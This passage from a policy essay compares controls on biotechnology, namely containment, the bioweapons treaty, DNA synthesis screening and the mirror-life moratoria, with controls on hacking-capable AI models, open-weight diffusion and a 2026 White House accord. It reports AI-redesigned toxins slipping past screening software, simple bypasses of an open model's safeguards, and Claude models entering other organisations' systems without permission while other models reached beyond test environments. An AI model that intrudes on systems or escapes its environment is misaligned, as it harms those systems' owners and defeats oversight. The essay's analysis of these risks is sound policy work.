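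Later evidence suggested the early fears were exaggerated. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus almost never infected mice. They ran these tests in a laboratory with the highest level of physical containment, so containment helped them learn something a continued halt would have left unknown. The NIH relaxed its rules repeatedly, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

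The good outcome is weaker evidence that containment would have worked against a serious hazard. If the organisms had been dangerous, the rules would still have allowed many laboratories to make them, and each would have relied on its staff to prevent an escape. In a 1977 interview quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg said the moratorium had been right at the time, but he did not know whether he would call for it again.

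### A ban without inspectors

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Governments had dealt with those separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect a month after the meeting. It forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exempts no group of states. It is therefore a technology-level ban on the weapons, though not on the biology needed to make them.

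The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, such as developing vaccines. Whether an activity is legal often depends on its purpose, so finding a laboratory full of anthrax bacteria may prove little about its owner's intentions. The American planners of 1946 had distrusted inspection of uranium plants for the same reason. The convention did not even create an inspectorate.

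The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used gene splicing to try to make diseases harder to treat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, beginning in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

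Member states later negotiated over an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. They may have been right about the draft, but without inspections, members still have little way to tell whether a state has given up these weapons or hidden them.

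The convention probably still had some effect. It gave governments that did not want biological weapons a reason to expect the same of others, and it made admitting to having them shameful. The United States had already abandoned its offensive programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for it. A ban without verification can work reasonably well on those who don't much value what they give up, but the Soviet leadership valued its programme highly.

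### Horsepox by mail order

Governments can also try to keep a disease from spreading by controlling samples of the microbe that causes it. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over, until only one American and one Russian laboratory officially had any. This works only as long as people need a sample to obtain the virus.

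In 2002 scientists built poliovirus, whose genetic sequence is only about 7,500 letters long, from synthetic DNA. This showed that they did not always need a sample of a virus to make it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, date private efforts to prevent the misuse of synthetic genes from that experiment. In 2017 news reports revealed that a team at the University of Alberta, led by the virologist David Evans, had made horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox with about 212,000 letters. The team ordered the DNA from a company, and the work took about half a year and cost around $100,000.

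Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, and the team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that the experiment showed others how to make smallpox itself. Not everyone with $100,000 could have done the same, because the work also relied on tacit knowledge that Evans's laboratory had gained from years of work with related viruses. But synthesis was becoming cheaper, so preventing its misuse is one of the fixed-capability targets that become harder to enforce each year.

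The experiment also weakened the protection that came from guarding the two remaining stocks of smallpox. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) describes a shift in American policy from controlling organisms to controlling genetic sequences. Scientists had published the smallpox sequence in the 1990s, so governments could no longer restrict access to it, but they could still monitor the companies that turn it into DNA.

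### Screening orders for DNA

Most biologists who need a gene send its sequence to a company that synthesizes the DNA. This makes synthesis companies a *chokepoint*, a service that people who want the technology usually have to use. The companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that a supplier normally makes. Screening software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews any close match. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the supplier cannot decide from the sequence alone whether to fill the order. Evans would probably have passed a customer check like this, because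 he was an established virologist at a university.

Screening is a safeguard on each supplier's own service, but its purpose is nonproliferation, so it fails if a customer can buy the same DNA from a company that does not screen. Companies that screen also bear costs that competitors without screening avoid, much like the alignment tax on a careful AI developer.

In April 2024 the White House tried to reduce this disadvantage with a framework that told federally funded biologists to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the US health department. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline.

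| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sequence to screen | 200 letters or more, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters or more |
| Evidence that screening works | Mainly the supplier's own word | Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| *Benchtop* machines, which make DNA inside the customer's laboratory | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
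| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers and screeners both report to federal authorities |

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the whole institution may be held responsible. The rules for benchtop machines are especially important because a laboratory with its own machine no longer needs to send its orders to a company. The government's answer is to build the check into the machine, so a control on a few companies becomes a system-level control on every new device.

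Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects that the new US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover machines already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about customers who split a purchase among several suppliers, each of which would see only part of it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its new work on time.

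The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people who receive federal money. The containment rules of 1976 had the same limit. NTI notes that a supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to. Congress could close this gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the act would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, and would test those companies with mock attacks. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) adds that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. A law would make those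 manufacturers' less careful competitors pay for screening as well.

An American law would not bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the American market could lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

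Partial screening helps more if attackers cannot tell where the gaps are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also proposes that suppliers and governments keep attackers uncertain enough about which suppliers might let an order through. If, for illustration, 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, a terrorist who chose a supplier at random would face a working check 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and might be reported to the police. One who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the checks entirely by ordering from them.

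### When AI disguises a toxin

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI tools for designing proteins can weaken this method by rewriting a protein so that it looks different but may still work the same way. Many of these tools are free to download, so nobody can withdraw them.

In 2023 a group led by Microsoft researchers began to test whether existing software would notice such redesigns. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of redesigned sequences passed undetected. Jacob Beal, a co-author whose team makes one of the screening programs, gave it 10,000 altered versions of one toxin. It caught almost none of them, he told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

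The group worked with makers of screening software on repairs before publishing its results in *Science* in October 2025. Engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The group also withheld some of its data, which a nonprofit shares only with people it has vetted. Goldwasser likewise recommends private warnings and repair before publication for weaknesses in encryption.

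If the software missed 3% of 10,000 dangerous designs, 300 would still pass. However, the 97% figure covers the designs that computers predicted were most likely to work. Only laboratory tests could show how many of the remaining designs would be toxic, and an attacker would face the same uncertainty. The repairs also help only at suppliers that install them. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected a harder problem in predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous. Software that looks for similarities to known threats cannot detect a threat unlike any on record.

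The study supports screening as a chokepoint in one important respect. Anyone who used the AI tools to design a toxin would still need to obtain DNA, so defenders did not have to restrict or change the tools. A small number of companies could update their screening software within months, whereas retrieving every copy of the tools would have been impossible.

### Mirror life and the limits of containment

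Many of life's molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. For example, natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A *mirror* bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one yet, but Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that many scientists expect such organisms to become possible eventually, and that some want to ban or severely restrict the research.

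On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the signatories had previously hoped to build them. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* notes that the group included two Nobel laureates and supported its warning with a 299-page technical report. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. They might respond poorly to reversed shapes, so mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.
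2. The viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check would mostly be unable to infect or digest them.
3. Some mirror bacteria could find enough food, because certain nutrients have no handedness. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist Deepa Agashe gives the example of bacteria that live on light and simple chemicals.
4. An escaped population could therefore spread through the environment, and nobody would know how to remove it.

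These dangers raise the standard for adequate containment. In 1976 scientists could tolerate a few thousand survivors from a spilled culture because they expected them to die out. A single mirror bacterium that found food, had no natural enemies and divided once a day would have more than a billion descendants after a month. Physical barriers would have to work every time in every laboratory, despite human error.

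The signatories doubted that biological containment, such as designing a mirror bacterium to need an artificial nutrient, would be enough. The bacterium might lose this dependence through mutation, or another scientist might deliberately remove it. A team that made a safely weakened strain would also have solved most of the problems of making a dangerous one, and others could learn from its success. This is another case of dynomight's second system problem.

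Critics object that the danger is a prediction from general biology, and that nobody can test the decisive claims without making the organism. They also argue that mirror bacteria might grow too slowly in nature to do much harm, since most food there has the wrong handedness for them. Mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away, so some scientists think an immediate ban is premature. Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on them. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes the wider debate over which research to restrict.

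That objection matters because mirror molecules have real uses even if mirror organisms do not. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, which could make them good medicines. The 2024 call did not oppose such molecules, but each one that scientists learn to make may bring a mirror cell closer. Work on building ordinary cells from scratch may do the same. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already made several of its basic parts.

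### Stopping something before it exists

Institutions have responded quickly to the threat of mirror life, which does not exist yet, but mostly with non-binding measures. A statement from a 2025 conference at Asilomar, fifty years after the first, opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the World Health Organization distinguished useful mirror molecules from mirror organisms that can reproduce, and advised scientists not to create the organisms.

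The United States went further in July 2026 with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms and for other research that makes biological agents more dangerous. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must also report such work when someone else pays for it. But privately funded researchers remain free to do it, and the government acknowledges that stopping them would take a new law. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that no country has yet banned mirror-life research by statute.

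Mirror life should be unusually easy to halt. No company sells it, no army depends on it, and few laboratories have the skills to work towards it. Some of the people best placed to build it led the campaign against it. By contrast, recombinant DNA was already a working technique with obvious uses in 1974, and its users accepted only a short pause. Like mirror life, superintelligence does not exist yet, but people who call for a halt to it face companies that expect large profits from the steps along the way.

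The agreement on mirror life has required scientists to give up very little so far, because nobody could make a mirror bacterium anyway. It may be harder to keep once a laboratory is close to making one, when the remaining steps may be cheap and the useful products valuable. An early halt also has less evidence behind it than a later one can have. Scientists in 1979 could test the dangers of recombinant bacteria in a secure laboratory, but the same kind of test for mirror bacteria would require creating them. Scientists can still study individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and this may show how immune systems respond.

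The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and using these to prepare for government rules, which might cover key enabling technologies as well as the finished organism. Limiting simple mirror molecules would hold back medicines and might turn researchers against the halt, but limiting only complete cells would let many laboratories come within a few steps of making one. Governments could also place checks on suppliers of specialised mirror-image building blocks, provided they do so while few people need to buy these materials.

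## AI models that are withheld and AI models that anyone can download

Unlike mirror life, AI that is good at breaking into computers already exists, so its developers have to decide who may use it. In 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, while the Chinese company Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3.

### A model for defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. These abilities came from general skill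 at programming and reasoning, so Anthropic could not easily remove them without making the model less useful.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to people who could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used it to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

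Ordinary customers waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported on 9 June that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5. Anthropic relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The same day, it gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which it described as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks on cyber work. Anthropic had first withheld a whole model, but it now restricts only some of the model's abilities for most users.

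### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

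If the researchers' confirmation rate holds for all 6,202 flaws, nearly 3,900 of them are serious. Even if Anthropic made all 530 of its reports in the six weeks since its announcement, reporting the rest of the serious flaws at that pace would take until about March 2027. Business customers repairing their own code worked faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public.

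Outsiders could not check most of these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, who led the 2016 encryption survey, complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which was at most partly right. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps AISI has seen.

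Schneier's complaint about missing details has more support. In June the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's public list had shown the same 27 repaired flaws since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Ten other flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline for disclosure. Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic did not update the list until the project was almost five months old. Some secrecy protects people who have not yet installed a repair, so a short list does not prove that little work took place. But it means that the evidence for the project's success comes mainly from Anthropic, especially for open-source software.

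### When others caught up

OpenAI reached a similar level almost immediately. By June its GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic could not have kept the ability scarce on its own, and the ability stayed scarce partly because OpenAI also restricted access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

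On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company withheld the weights for only two weeks, so that selected security partners could test the model first. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach Mythos Preview's level within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

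At least one test supports a later date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies a different Chinese model as the first open one to match Mythos 5 on AISI's newest simulated attacks. Moonshot AI published that model's weights in November. Defenders therefore had between five and seven months after the April announcement before anyone could download a comparable model, depending on which test best reflects real attacks.

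### Why a developer cannot take back a download

In mid-June the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available worldwide again about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No government could suspend GLM-5.3 in the same way, because copies are on computers that Z.ai does not control.

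A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. But publishing the weights has benefits too. Organisations can run the model without sending private data to its developer, researchers can examine it, and nobody can change or discontinue the version that users rely on.

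GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak to begin with. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was also testing its own product, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro put up little resistance. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a joint test of Moonshot's model by AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

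Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners time to look for problems but gave everyone else little time to prepare. Maintainers needed about two weeks on average to fix a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

### Measuring the delay

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about equally well, then counted the months between their releases.

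AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

A longer test put the models in a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack had 32 steps and would have taken an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders, so the test is better for ranking the models than for estimating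 their chances of success in a real attack.

Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025, so the delay had shortened. Other measurements differ. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their average delay for 2026 was slightly longer than the three months Epoch had measured in October 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied a separate Epoch index of hacking ability to GLM-5.3. CAISI (2026) assessed both general and hacking ability in GLM-5.2.

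| Who measured | Open model | Ability | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
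| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Newer simulated networks | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |

Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the reverse. The organisations tested different models on different tasks, and a model's abilities can vary widely from task to task. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of building attacks. But on 41 especially demanding tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 would not have helped an attacker who needed that ability, however short its average lag behind closed models.

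Closed models made a large jump in April, but GLM-5.2's scores only matched those of models from before the jump. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat that progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro provided most of the answer by November, and AISI concluded that the delay between closed and open models had "broadly held". Even so, the capabilities that people could download had become much more dangerous. If the delay stays constant while the frontier advances quickly, defenders have the same number of months to prepare for each new danger, but the dangers keep growing.

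These delays apply to people with access to data-centre chips. People running models at home wait longer for a comparable one. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single gaming chip were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on general tests, and possibly further behind in practical use. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming chip.

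Few attackers need to run the model on their own hardware, because they can rent chips cheaply. Governments could require rental companies to check their customers, but these checks would no longer help once a dangerous model could run on an ordinary computer.

### Chips, stolen weights and distillation

Advanced chips are the best-known chokepoint for AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the cost of matching a model falls tenfold every two years, as in the earlier illustration, a country with a seventh of the computing power would be about 20 months behind. The measured delays are about a third of that or less.

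The comparison is crude, because no developer uses a whole country's chips for one model. Chinese developers have also had ways around the shortage, including renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

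Suppose a developer's models are five months behind when they appear and fall further behind until the next release. On average, they are eight months behind if the developer releases a new model every six months, and 11 months behind if it releases one every year. The rule might therefore give defenders about three more months, or longer if each new model also started further behind. But attackers can use the best open model from any developer, so the rule has to slow every developer. It slows the frontier in China and delays dangerous abilities that no open model has yet, but it can't take away abilities that people have already downloaded.

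The theft of a model's weights could end the delay at once. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have used it before most maintainers had heard about the flaws in their software. Good security keeps a given capability out of reach only until another developer publishes a comparable model. It also slows rivals at the frontier, because they have to train their own models instead of copying the latest one.

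*Distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets rivals learn from a model without stealing it. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

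The performance of Chinese models gives some evidence for each view. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do well on selected tests but do not match the original's overall performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at the hardest attacks. A model can't easily learn from examples that the stronger model's safeguards block.

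Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the memorandum's claim no longer held consistently, citing the hacking skills of the earlier GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence that distillation is not the whole explanation, because Z.ai improved the model's hacking by letting it practise, and Anthropic had kept its own best hacking model from the public. Distillation could still have supplied the general programming ability that this practice built on.

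Stopping distillation would therefore slow the developers who follow the leaders, but probably by less than the full measured delay. It would also do much less to limit the spread of a particular capability once an open model has that capability, because other developers can distill the open model and no company can cut them off by closing their accounts.

### Does strict control push users towards open models?

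A company that restricts its models may lose customers to models with fewer restrictions. American businesses have already adopted Chinese models. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used of the more than 400 models on the service OpenRouter, and that Microsoft was considering Chinese models for its own platforms. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report on the trend that gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

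The congressional report attributes the trend to the models' low prices, good performance and ease of customisation, so strict safeguards do not seem to be the main cause. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company could save a great deal by switching to the cheaper model even if both had the same safeguards.

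Evidence of displacement is more direct in security work. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Other defenders could face the same problem. Anthropic's three levels of access may keep some of these users, if small teams can qualify and get approval quickly.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June might have been a useful test of whether restrictions drive customers to other models, because they lost access to a leading American model for reasons unrelated to price. GLM-5.2 became popular at the same time, but it was also new and unusually good. Unless researchers compare customers who lost access with similar ones who had never used Fable 5, the timing is weak evidence that the suspension drove people to GLM-5.2. Longer restrictions, such as Anthropic's November pause on general releases, could provide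 a better test.

For public safety, it matters more where attackers go than where ordinary customers go. If a company's safeguards stop 90% of attempted misuse, and a share *d* of attackers switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the share of misuse that remains is 0.1 × (1 − *d*) + *d*. That is 19% if 10% of attackers switch and 82% if 80% switch. Because attackers have the strongest reason to switch, the company's safeguards protect the public best while no comparable open model exists, and afterwards they mostly stop careless attackers.

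### What to do about open models

Some people want to restrict the release of dangerous model weights, and their best argument is that a release cannot be undone. *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese AI systems as a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open models with hacking skills near the frontier.

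The strongest open models come from China, where American law does not apply. The House committee chairmen behind the congressional report want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This ban could protect the government from hidden faults in the models, but it would not stop criminals from using them. The United States would need China's cooperation to keep the next such model from spreading. Z.ai's decision to test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it suggests that Chinese developers recognise some of the danger, though supporters of restriction want a much longer period.

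Another possibility is to publish safer open models, so that lawful users have less reason to choose unsafe ones. The chairmen recommend building up American open models alongside their proposed restrictions. AISI thinks that developers could reduce the risk by combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but that no current approach guarantees safety. A cheap and capable American model could well attract companies that chose a Chinese one for its price, but not attackers, who would prefer the model that helped them most. If the American model's safeguards failed, attackers would also have another model to use.

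Z.ai makes a different argument for openness. According to Baptista and Chen, the company thinks small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, not only the organisations that a few companies select. What happened in Glasswing partly supports this, since repairs lagged most in open-source projects. But the maintainers of those projects lacked time to write repairs, so a free model that finds still more flaws would help them only if it also did much of the repair work.

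Others accept that these abilities will spread and prefer to focus on defence. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls claiming that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He had expected more attacks but no sudden collapse. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he had seen little public evidence of major harm.

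Lambert's evidence about GLM-5.3 is a weaker guide to the effects of a release in April than he suggests. By late August, large software companies had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to repair flaws. Attackers with the model in April would have found those flaws still open. The mild effects of GLM-5.3 might therefore be partly due to the restrictions that Lambert thinks were unnecessary. A month is also a short time for serious attacks to be planned, discovered and traced to a particular model.

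In October researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October", and reports of successful hacks increased. Lambert still largely defended his position, but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly and turbulent period. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders may have found the flaws before attackers did.

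Finding a flaw first helps users only once the repair reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model identified what the repairs were for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Each public repair by a project like Glasswing can therefore give attackers a hint. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a harmful website before a working attack could harm them.

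Software companies can reduce this danger without restricting anyone's access to AI by shortening the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' computers. That is easier with a browser that updates itself than with software at a hospital or a power company, which may have to test each fix before installing it.

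## The White House accord and the race between developers

Anthropic and Z.ai each decided alone how to release a model with strong hacking skills. On 29 September 2026, executives from six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) made a joint promise about safety by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, so the accord covers existing systems.

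The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

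1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the people who run the controls and both sets of auditors.

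All four layers are system-level controls that several companies have promised to adopt at once. They could lower the chance that any one of these companies' systems causes a catastrophe, but they do not limit how many such systems exist or how fast companies build stronger ones. They also do not apply to the Chinese developers of the strongest open models.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company that broke its promise would therefore risk little more than embarrassment if the breach were discovered. The text leaves room for later laws,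 and Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### What an outside review can establish

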